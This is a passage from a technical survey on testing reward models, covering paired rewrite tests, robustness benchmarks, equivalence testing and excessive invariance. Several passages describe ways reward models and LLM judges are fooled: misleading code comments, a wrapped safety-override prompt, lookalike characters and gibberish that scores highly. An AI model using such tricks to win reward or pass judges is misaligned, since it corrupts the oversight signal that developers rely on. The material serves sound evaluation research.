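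*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), turns preference data into written rules. A language model reads a pair of responses and the annotator's choice, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has a language model judge which response each principle favours. It retains the principles that agree with the annotators most often. The method then tests the resulting list, called a constitution, by checking how well a language model that follows it can reproduce the original choices.

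In one test, the team reversed every label in a dataset. A model following the extracted constitution then matched 61% of the reversed choices on unseen pairs, compared with 34% for a model told to pick the better answer. When the team applied the method to real labels, favouring overly long answers predicted 57% of the choices in data from LMArena and 58% in PRISM. Favouring neutrality over information predicted 41% of the relevant choices in LMArena and 58% in PRISM.

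Findeis and colleagues caution that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. Their method also works only from the choices, so it cannot identify the effect of anything that never varied between the answers. Movva and colleagues compared this method with one that uses sparse autoencoders. They found that 28 of its top 50 principles were significant predictors, compared with 43 of 50 autoencoder features, and that it missed the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena. But its principles were broader, and each method found some predictors that the other missed. The section on retraining covers imbalances that researchers have found in the training data of the Skywork reward models.

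### Choices and the reasons behind them

Apart from the relabelling experiment, these analyses show only correlations. Two responses differ in many ways, and a choice between them doesn't reveal which difference decided it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that small classes mattered and alphabetical order did not, but a standard Bradley–Terry model treats the two explanations as equally plausible. The paper's remedy is to put the model's inferences into plain language and let people correct them, which made the model's predictions of people's later choices more accurate.

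Asking people for their reasons has limits, though. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 crowd workers choose between pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. On four of each person's 20 trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Workers did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. In 21% of the swaps, the justification drew on the rejected response. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet. In another 34.5%, the justification still fitted the original choice, so people often retained something of their reasons without noticing the switch. The result makes annotators' explanations weaker evidence about why they chose as they did, but it doesn't estimate how many real labels are wrong, since annotation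 projects don't normally swap answers.

Wu also measured what unreliable labels do to a reward model, by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the HH-RLHF training pairs:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

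Accuracy holds up because random swaps weaken preferences without reversing them. If annotators favour an answer with probability p and a share s of the labels is swapped, the probability in the data becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

Swapping 30% of labels shrinks a 70% preference to 58%. The favoured answer should still score higher, but the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores falls from 0.85 to 0.32. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it hardly reflects the change. In Wu's experiments, swapping about 16% of labels halved the average gap for a small model, and swapping about 33% halved it for a larger one. Swaps do far more damage when they fall on the pairs with the narrowest gaps. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, almost none of the original signal remained.

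Meanwhile, the scores depended more on length as more labels were swapped, at least up to 30%. Wu's summary reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but 0.16 is an ordinary correlation and 0.39 is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. The ordinary correlation falls back to 0.15 at 50% swaps because the scores bunch together near zero. The rank correlation at that point is 0.39, even though randomly swapping half the labels leaves no information in the choices about length or anything else. The tendency to score longer answers higher therefore most likely came from the network and its training procedure.

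## Paired tests with changes that should not matter

A trained model may not use a pattern in its training data, even if that pattern predicts the labels. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a clear case of this in models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of the label "contradiction" in the training data were ten times higher. Yet neither of the two models they tested relied on this pattern. One of them also did not use three other patterns that the second model, trained on the same data, used. We therefore have to test a particular reward model to learn what it reacts to, because counts over preference data cannot tell us.

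Researchers test whether a reward model ignores what it should by running paired tests with a change that should not matter, such as a synonym, a typo, a new layout or an irrelevant web link. It is hard to change only one thing. It is also harder than it seems to conclude from many such pairs that a model is invariant.

### Rewriting a response twice

The simplest way to measure an attribute's effect is to sort unedited responses by whether they have the attribute and compare the two groups' average scores. If cheerful answers score a point higher than gloomy ones, but the gloomy ones also contain more typos, the reward model may be reacting to the typos and ignoring the mood. The correlations between score and length in the previous section have the same weakness, since the longer answers may also have been better.

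We could instead ask a language model to make each cheerful answer gloomy and change nothing else. But language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected typos without being instructed to, so comparing originals with rewrites still mixes the effect of the attribute being tested with the effect of the corrections. They therefore rewrite the response a second time to restore the attribute, then compare the two rewrites, since both have had their typos corrected.

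Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of response y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. RATE calculates one difference for each response:

- If y has the attribute: score of Re(Re(y, 0), 1) − score of Re(y, 0)
- If y lacks the attribute: score of Re(y, 1) − score of Re(Re(y, 1), 0)

Averaging these differences over all responses estimates the attribute's average effect on the score. Averaging separately over responses that had the attribute and those that lacked it gives two more estimates, which can differ because removing cheerfulness from a cheerful answer may not have the opposite effect of adding it to a gloomy one.

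To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they could safely assume to be zero. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, and then added typos only to the reviews that did. One review went through these versions:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
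| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero. As the team misspelled more of the words, the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate both fell further below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

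A little algebra shows why this works and what it assumes. Let the score be g(w) + h(s), where w is the attribute and s stands for everything the rewriter might change by accident, such as spelling. For a response that has the attribute, with original surface s₀ and rewritten surfaces s₁ and s₂, the two comparisons are

Single rewrite: g(1) − g(0) + h(s₀) − h(s₁)

Double rewrite: g(1) − g(0) + h(s₂) − h(s₁)

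The last two terms of the double rewrite cancel on average if s₁ and s₂ come from the same distribution. RATE therefore assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The first assumption would fail if the rewriter added facts when lengthening an answer and deleted them when shortening it. RATE also assumes that the score is a sum of this kind, so that a typo lowers the score as much in a cheerful answer as in a gloomy one. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are correct on average under these assumptions, and present the proof as showing that the method can work, without claiming that it always will.

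On several leading reward models, comparing averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also looked at a reward model whose developers had tried to remove this bias from an earlier one. By RATE's estimate, the newer model had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity. But no one has a perfect rewrite to check against, so people still have to judge whether the rewriter changed the right thing.

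### Deciding what counts as irrelevant

Few edits are completely irrelevant to an answer's quality. *SANE* (2026), a method for testing language models that act as judges, points out that formatting may not matter to a score for faithfulness but does matter to one for professionalism. A reward model usually has to fold both into a single number. If it takes something off for a badly formatted answer, that may be exactly what people want. (Whether people agree with reward models about length, flattery and jargon is a question for the section on retraining.)

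Wu and colleagues raise this objection against their own benchmark, reWordBench. Putting quotation marks around an answer doesn't change its meaning, but arguably makes its style worse and so justifies a lower score. So they test rankings instead of raw scores. They apply the same kind of change to a good answer and a bad one, and check whether the good one still wins. If the waste-site answer and the ditch answer are both in quotation marks, both look odd, but the waste-site answer is still better advice.

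These tests work only if the change does about the same damage to both answers. One change in reWordBench deletes a random word from each answer. That is usually harmless, but deleting "not" from "do not pour it into the ditch" turns good advice into bad. Wu and colleagues retry a deletion if the new text scores below 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity, though such a measure could easily fail to catch a deleted "not". *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter check. A language model estimates how likely the original is to imply the edited text, and the reverse, and the check uses the lower estimate. Checking only the first direction would let through an edit that dropped important context.

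Rankings also don't show changes in the size of the gaps between scores, which matter in training. Wu and colleagues found that some changes to the input hardly affected accuracy but drastically shifted the scores, so they regard their accuracy figures as something like a lower bound on the problem.

### Rankings that small changes reverse

The benchmark applies 28 changes to RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Some of the changes follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation or appending a random web address. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases, and errors from converting text to speech and back. The rest target programming, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models that produce scores and three language models that pick the better of two answers. The results for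 one of the scoring models, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, show how much depends on the change:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Add spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Replace letters in 30% of words | 91% | 85% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both answers | 91% | 75% |
| Swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
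| Label correct code "bad" and wrong code "good" in comments | 93% | 22% |
| Label both pieces of code "bad" in comments | 93% | 93% |

A human reader would not notice the lookalike letters, but the model processes them as different symbols, and its accuracy falls most of the way to the 50% it would get by guessing.

The mathematics result comes from a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct solution puts its final number in a box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". After Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, scores fell for the correct solutions and rose for the wrong ones. Some of the original 95% accuracy therefore came from recognising the box. Not every model relied on this. InternLM2-20B's accuracy went from 94% to 95% after the swap.

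The comments in the code do not affect what the programs do, but they carry meaning, and a person who trusted them would also be misled. Accuracy held when both programs were labeled "bad", so the model seems to have treated the labels as evidence about which program was better. Prompts that tell a chatbot to forget its safety rules also carry meaning. When one of these was wrapped around the request, one of the three language-model judges dropped from 91% to 8% accuracy on safety questions, meaning that it nearly always preferred the harmful answer to the refusal.

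Accuracy sometimes rose, as when labelling both programs "bad" increased another scoring model's accuracy from 70% to 91%. That is also a failure of invariance, and averaging it with the falls would make the model look steadier than it is. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original data lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score may well pick the wrong one.

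### Training a model to ignore paraphrases

To train their reward model with a penalty for reacting to paraphrases, Wu and colleagues used numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and had a language model paraphrase every response. With r for the reward model's score, y for a response, y′ for its paraphrase and s for the human rating, the loss for each example was

(r(y) − s)² + 10 × (r(y) − r(y′))²

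The first term rewards agreement with the rating, and the second is the penalty. The two resulting models compare as follows:

| Type of question | Original inputs: standard | Original inputs: with penalty | Changed inputs: standard | Changed inputs: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
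| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

In three of the four categories, the model became somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs and more accurate on changed ones. It also became steadier under kinds of change that were not in its training data. Across all the changes to chat questions other than paraphrasing, its accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points instead of 15.9. Simply adding the paraphrases to the training data, with the same ratings as the originals, helped less.

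Safety was the exception. The penalty made the model less accurate there on both original and changed inputs, although it reduced the drop in accuracy between them from 9.2 points to 5.8. Wu and colleagues think the model got worse because their training data contained no safety examples.

The penalised model was also somewhat better at choosing answers. Wu and colleagues had a chatbot write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. Llama 3 70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, judged the results. It preferred the penalised model's choices in up to 59% of cases, and still preferred them when the two answers were almost equally long. The team did not use human judges.

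### Why implicit scores depend more on wording

A language model trained with direct preference optimisation can serve as an implicit reward model, whose scores depend on how likely the model is to write each response. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with ordinary, explicit ones built from the same language models and trained on the same comparisons. They trained both kinds to prefer four sentences expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every paraphrase correctly, while the implicit ones were correct about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, despite making no mistakes on the original sentences.

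The explanation lies in how a training step on one comparison affects the score of some other response. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, a list of numbers that we can call h. If training changes only the final layer, the other response's score changes by a positive number times

h(other response) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

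where the dot multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The score rises if the response resembles the chosen one internally more than it resembles the rejected one. "Seal the tin" and "close the lid tightly" probably have similar representations, so teaching the model to prefer one also teaches it to prefer the other.

An implicit reward model's scores also depend on the exact words. Raising the score of "seal the tin" means making "seal" a more probable first word, and since the probabilities of all possible first words add up to 1, "close" tends to become less probable. A paraphrase that starts with "close" can therefore lose score even though it means the same thing. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with one-word responses and fixed representations, an implicit model never does better than chance on words it has not seen in training.

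They also tested the explanation that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to tell whether a route visits every point of a network exactly once and returns to its start. The implicit models judged new routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not produce any valid ones, so recognising good answers evidently doesn't require being able to write them.

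The results on realistic data are more mixed:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics questions | 98.8% | 51.5% |

On general chat, the explicit models stayed ahead after paraphrasing and translation, but they lost 8.7 points while the implicit models lost only 4.4. Razin and colleagues argue that even the ordinary test partly measures how models handle new wording, because new answers express familiar kinds of content in new words. That would explain why the implicit models were behind from the start. The mathematics result supports this argument more directly. But the implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics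 and code, so they do not generalise worse in every respect.

### An audit of 26 reward models

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measure a reward model's confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the better answer, which is a finer measure than accuracy. For each pair of answers, they subtract the confidence after a change from the confidence before it. They then calculate an effect size by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. To see whether chance could explain the result, they randomly flip the signs of the differences many times and count how often the average is as large as the real one. If the change had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so averages that large should be common.

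The researchers tested 26 reward models on ten changes. Five affect the prompt, such as typos or an irrelevant username, and five affect the responses, such as synonyms, translation or heavier formatting. They adjusted the significance threshold to limit the share of false alarms that come from testing so many combinations. They report that 21 of the 26 models failed on chat questions, but their results table marks a significant loss of confidence for 22. Of those, 15 lost confidence under both prompt and response changes. Translation caused a significant loss in 22 models and synonyms in 20.

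The synonym result is more worrying. If someone asks a question in English and gets two answers in another language, both may be nearly useless, so a reward model could reasonably have lower confidence in which is better. That drop in confidence is harder to justify for synonyms, unless the substitutions were clumsy enough to change the meaning.

The effects were smaller for mathematics and code than for chat and safety. This is consistent with the large effect of swapped answer formats in reWordBench, because that swap gave the wrong solutions the format that had always marked the right ones, and none of the ten changes in the audit does that.

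Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts what happens in training. They took five reward models with small effects and five with large ones, and used each to train two policies, one on clean data and one on data with the same kinds of change. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style and format. The larger a reward model's effects in the audit, the worse the policy trained on changed data did (a rank correlation of −0.88). The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten reward models, but it suggests that these sensitivities carry over to the policy.

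Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. The test measures only losses of confidence, so it would not flag a model that became more confident. One model in the Skywork series became more confident when the responses gained headings and lists, with an effect size of 0.49, larger than many of the losses that counted as failures. The audit also passes any model without a significant loss, which is a common mistake in claims of invariance.

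### Showing that a change has no effect

Suppose a reward model scores ten answers and then a paraphrase of each. Five of the paraphrases score 1 point higher than the originals and five score 1 point lower. The average gap is zero, so no test of the average will find a difference, however many answers we add in the same proportions. Yet rewording changes the score of every answer. With β at 0.05, as in the earlier examples, a gap of 1 point multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing the higher-scoring wording over the other by nearly 500 million.

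The mean absolute gap avoids this problem. We drop the signs before averaging, so the ten gaps average 1 instead of 0. RATE and the audit both report signed averages, which are right for finding a consistent bias but cannot rule out large effects in opposite directions.

Such cancellation is common in practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines language models that developers have shrunk to save memory and that are supposed to behave like the originals. Two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 percentage points in accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems. But on 9.1% of the problems the first version was right and the second wrong, and on 8.5% the second was right and the first wrong. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between original and compressed models. In 145 of them the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the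 models differed in which questions they answered correctly.

Even without cancellation, an insignificant gap may only mean that the test was too small. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it. We first choose a margin, the largest gap we would call negligible. Then we run two one-sided tests, one against a true average gap at or above the margin and one against a true average gap at or below minus the margin. We conclude that the average gap is negligible only if we can reject both. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

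Take a margin of 0.2 points, which corresponds to a 55% chance of preferring one wording. Suppose the average gap between answers and their paraphrases is 0.05 and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1. The conclusion then depends on the number of pairs:

| Pairs | 90% interval for the average gap | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.29 to 0.39 | No | Not shown |
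| 400 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

With 25 pairs, the ordinary test finds no gap, but it would also miss a true gap of 0.3. With 10,000 pairs, the gap is clearly real but negligible by the standard we set. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a real case in which four language models did detectably better or worse on puzzles in Korean than in English, but by at most 4.8 percentage points, well within a margin of 10.

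Singh gives a formula for the number of pairs needed. With standard deviation d and margin m, an equivalence test has an 80% chance of success, if the true gap is zero, with about

(2.49 × d / m)²

pairs. In the paraphrase example that is 155. Halving the margin quadruples the number. By the same formula, Singh's comparison of compressed models would have needed 2,730 problems for a margin of 2 percentage points, and it had 1,000. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had stated a margin in advance.

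The equivalence test in the table concerns only the average gap. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the mean absolute gap in the example is 0.8, and about 84% of the individual gaps exceed the margin of 0.2. This reward model has no consistent preference for or against paraphrases, but it is far from invariant to wording. To show invariance, we would need a confidence interval for the mean absolute gap that lies below the margin, or evidence that very few individual gaps exceed it.

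The mean absolute gap also includes the effect of anything the rewriter changed by accident. These errors cancel in RATE's signed average, but they add up when the signs are dropped. A large mean absolute gap may therefore come from clumsy paraphrases, while a small one is good evidence that neither the wording nor the accidental changes affected the scores much. Language models used as judges add further noise because they may score the same text differently each time. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the variance of the scores across rewordings by their variance across exact repeats. A ratio above 1 means that rewording causes more variation than repetition does.

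The hardest choice is the margin. The translation study allowed 3 points on a 100-point scale, because this was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. Reward models have no common scale, so their margins need to be set relative to something else, such as the typical gap between a chosen and a rejected answer. The margin also depends on how the scores are used. A gap of 0.2 hardly matters when comparing two finished answers, but in training with β at 0.05, it multiplies the odds of one wording over the other by about 55.

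## Paired tests with changes that should matter

A reward model can pass a paraphrase test by barely responding to any change in an answer. To rule this out, we also have to change something that people think makes the answer better or worse, and check that the score moves in the right direction. If the score doesn't change, the model shows excessive invariance, a failure researchers first studied in image classifiers.

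### Image classifiers that ignored the image

By 2018, researchers knew well that a change too small for people to see could make an image classifier change its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for the opposite failure, in which the image changes a lot and the answer stays the same. They built a network that can also run backwards, turning its final list of numbers into the image that produces it. Only some of these numbers decide the classification, one for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The team combined the category numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same category probabilities as the first. A search on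 an ordinary network, which cannot run backwards, had much the same result.

Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on the training loss, cross-entropy. Once a network has enough information to predict the label, cross-entropy does not train it to use all the other differences between categories. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same form, with the annotator's choice in place of the correct label. So if length and tone already predict most of the annotators' choices, learning to check whether the advice is true reduces a reward model's loss only slightly.

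*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) showed that making a classifier less sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter can also make it ignore changes that should. A common defence against tiny changes trains a classifier to keep its answer whenever an image changes by less than a fixed amount. But the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. In one of the paper's examples, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a tennis ball was slightly larger, by a standard measure, than a change that removed the ball. A classifier that ignores all changes up to that size must also ignore the ball's removal.

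They tested this with handwritten digits. For each digit, they found a similar training image of a different digit and copied over only the strokes that distinguished it, typically changing about 25 of the image's 784 pixels. In 55% of cases, people then read the image as a different digit. On those images, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 54% of the time, and one designed to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed 38% of the time. Another robust classifier did better than the ordinary one, at 58%. When the team changed many pixels slightly instead of a few pixels a lot, the ordinary classifier and nearly all the robust ones agreed with people 0% of the time.

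### How a penalty on paraphrases can remove a preference

Training a reward model to ignore paraphrases carries a similar risk, because some paraphrases change the meaning. Take the penalty that Wu and colleagues used in reWordBench, which adds ten times the squared gap between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. Suppose the score depends only on harm, with weight b, and the human ratings correspond to a weight b*. Let V be the variance of harm across answers, and D the average squared change in harm that the paraphraser introduces by accident. Apart from noise in the ratings, the average loss is

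V(b − b*)² + 10Db²

which is smallest when

b = b* × V / (V + 10D)

If D is zero, the penalty leaves the weight alone. If D is a tenth of V, the penalty halves it. Testing on more paraphrases from the same source would make this look like progress, since the model would now react less to all of them, including those that changed the advice. Only a test that deliberately varies the harm would reveal the lost weight. (The section on retraining covers methods that teach sensitivity and invariance together.)

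### Deleting the question

An answer's quality depends on the question, so a reward model that ignored the question would be seriously flawed. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested for this flaw on mathematics problems. The reward models they used estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and learned from solutions labelled right or wrong instead of comparisons.

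Xu and colleagues generated 32 solutions to each problem, altered the input and measured how much each score changed. Deleting the entire problem statement generally changed the scores least. Cutting the second half of the solution often changed them more, and removing everything except the final answer changed them more than any other deletion. Replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones, so that the solution no longer matched the problem, also had a much larger effect than deleting the problem. The team concludes that these models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent.

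They also checked what this means for choosing between solutions. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. These are the average percentages of problems solved across four test sets:

| What the reward model received | Qwen solver, best of 16 | Llama solver, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
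| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Without the question, selection kept about 80% of its benefit for the Qwen solver and about 70% for the Llama solver, though the Qwen benefit was only 2.1 points to begin with. Xu and colleagues call both losses minor, but for the Llama solver, deleting the question hurt selection as much as deleting half the solution.

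The last row shows that these reward models do use the question when they have one, since attaching the wrong question eliminated the benefit for the Llama solver. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers and makes the goal clear, so much of the question's content remains after the question is deleted. A teacher could also mark many of these solutions without seeing the question. An unchanged score after deletion is therefore weak evidence of excessive invariance. Attaching the wrong question is a better test, because a good solution then no longer answers the question.

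*Poolwise* ran that test on six reward models for chat, three of them trained on comparisons. Moving answers to randomly chosen other prompts lowered their scores by an average of 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model. Between 88% and 99% of answers scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four wrong ones, compared with 20% expected by chance. Rewording the prompt accounted for at most 5% of the variation in the same models' scores. Ignoring the prompt therefore cannot explain why rewording had so little effect.

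Deletion also matters more in chat than in mathematics. With real prompts, the average score for a prompt's answers correlated with the average human rating at between 0.40 and 0.58. When *Poolwise* replaced every prompt with the same bland instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

### When the question decides which answer is better

A reward model could detect a random wrong prompt just by checking whether the answer is on topic. It is harder for the model to detect that a different question reverses the ranking of two sensible answers. If the man with the old paint thinner wants to keep using it, for example, letting the sediment settle and pouring off the clear liquid is better advice than taking the tin to the waste site.

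Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the reward into a part that depends on the response alone and a part that also depends on the prompt:

r(x, y) = g(y) + h(x, y)

Mao and colleagues argue that ordinary training overlooks the prompt. If each pair of answers appears under only one prompt, the g part alone can fit every comparison. They point out that the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers may then grow only because the model has learned to tell the responses apart. A reward model that relied only on g would always rank the waste site above reusing the thinner, or always below it, whatever the man had asked.

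*RMGAP* (2026) tests for this with four responses in different styles, each matched to its own prompt. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a request for a workshop explanation for teenagers. If every pair of responses is compared under both of its prompts, a model that ignores the prompt will be right half the time. Two models from the Skywork series were right 70.0% and 64.7% of the time, so they did respond to the prompt, but often not enough to rank the right response first. Language models wrote the prompts, and some of the prompts may not clearly favour one response.

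### Small errors of substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) kept the question the same and changed the answer. For most kinds of question, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers, so that reward models could not identify the errors from differences between two authors' styles. One correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes it false, but a reward model gave the correct version 4.48 and the false one 4.47. A longer false version scored 4.66. With β at 0.05, as in the earlier examples, optimal training would multiply the odds of the correct answer over the short false one by only 1.2, and the odds of the long false answer over the correct one by about 37.

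The benchmark has 1,327 such questions on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, with each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The team tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the highest average, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, had these results:

| Style of the two answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer more elaborate | 89.0% |
| Same style | 74.7% |
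| Incorrect answer more elaborate | 46.6% |

When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, accuracy fell to 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. These figures date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

The 74.7% accuracy on answers in the same style shows that errors did affect the score, but a more elaborate style often outweighed them. An accuracy below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored the errors. Accuracy also can't distinguish a near tie, like the one over Schrödinger's cat, from a large gap in the wrong direction. To measure excessive invariance, we would need to compare the score gap caused by an error with the gap caused by a change of style.

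Reward models that did better on RM-Bench tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.55 across several kinds of task, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But this result comes from only four reward models, and the correlation falls just short of statistical significance.

Ordinary preference data may do little to train a reward model to check a whole answer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut the responses in three preference datasets to their first 50% or 40% before training, which barely affected the resulting models' accuracy. Cutting them to 25% reduced accuracy only slightly more. The beginning of a response was usually enough to learn which response annotators preferred. A model trained on these data may therefore have had little training in catching late errors, as when an answer recommends the waste site but adds in its last line that the ditch is quicker. However,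 the experiment does not show that models trained on full responses ignore the endings, and the mathematics models that Xu and colleagues tested clearly did not.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for text that people would recognise as nonsense but that a leading reward model would score highly. Nearly all of the text they found outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random strings scored far lower than those answers, so the model did not ignore meaning in general. The search found patterns that raised the score enough to outweigh any reduction for lack of meaning. In ordinary training, a policy is unlikely to produce such text because it is penalised for drifting from the reference model.

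### Searching for differences that nobody has named

Researchers find excessive invariance less often than excessive sensitivity, partly because it is harder to look for. A tester can find excessive sensitivity by trying hundreds of harmless edits and seeing which ones make the score jump. Excessive invariance produces no jump, so the tester has to think of a difference that matters before writing a pair of answers to test it. Someone who never thought about the neighbour's well would not write the ditch answer. RM-Bench mostly covers errors that are easy to specify, such as false facts, failed code tests and wrong results in mathematics.

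Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) object in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* that earlier tests require someone to name the relevant attribute in advance. Their method uses the reward model's own scores to steer language models towards good responses that score badly and bad responses that score well. On two safety datasets, it found wrongly scored good responses more often than a method based on named attributes, though it had no such advantage for bad responses. The search still needs one language model that reliably writes good responses and another that reliably writes bad ones. Both learn what counts as good from the preference data, so the search is also likely to miss differences that the data didn't cover.

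Research on perception offers a way to look for differences without specifying them in advance. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Researchers make a model metamer by adjusting an artificial input until a network's internal activity matches its activity for a natural input, and then present the result to people. If the network ignores the same things people do, people should recognise the metamer as the original object or word.

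*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main experiments, in which Feather and colleagues (2023) tested more than a dozen image networks and two speech networks. People could recognise some of the metamers that matched a network's early layers. Those that matched the deep layers resembled noise, and people did little better than chance at identifying which of 16 kinds of object they showed. Training networks to withstand small adversarial changes made the metamers more recognisable than any other remedy did, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. The same training could reduce excessive invariance to large changes and increase it for small ones, which would reconcile this result with the 2019 experiment on digits. That experiment used small changes of roughly the kind that the classifiers had learned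 to ignore, whereas a metamer can be very far from the original.

A reward model would need a different version of the test, because its output is a single number. If the input has d numbers and the output has one, then at least d − 1 independent directions of small change leave the output the same. Text changes in discrete steps, so this is only a rough guide, but ties between very different answers should be common. Many of these ties are reasonable. A short answer may deserve the same score as a longer one with an extra tip and an extra mistake. A tie is a problem only if people clearly prefer one of the answers.

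We could start with the waste-site answer and have a language model write many other answers to the same question. We would keep those that score within, say, 0.05 of the original, then use a separate embedding model to select the ones that differ most in meaning. People would choose between each of these and the original without seeing the scores, and explain their choice. Equal scores predict an even split. If 80% of people preferred the waste-site answer to the ditch answer, the Bradley–Terry gap should have been ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, instead of roughly zero. With 50 judges, the 80% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

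As a control, the test would need pairs with unequal scores, to check whether differences in the model's scores predict these judges' choices. Judges should also rate how strongly they prefer an answer, because an even split can come from two groups with strong and opposite preferences. A stricter version would look for answers with the same internal representation just before the last layer, which computes the score. No change to the last layer could then give them different scores, whereas answers that only have equal scores may still differ inside the model.

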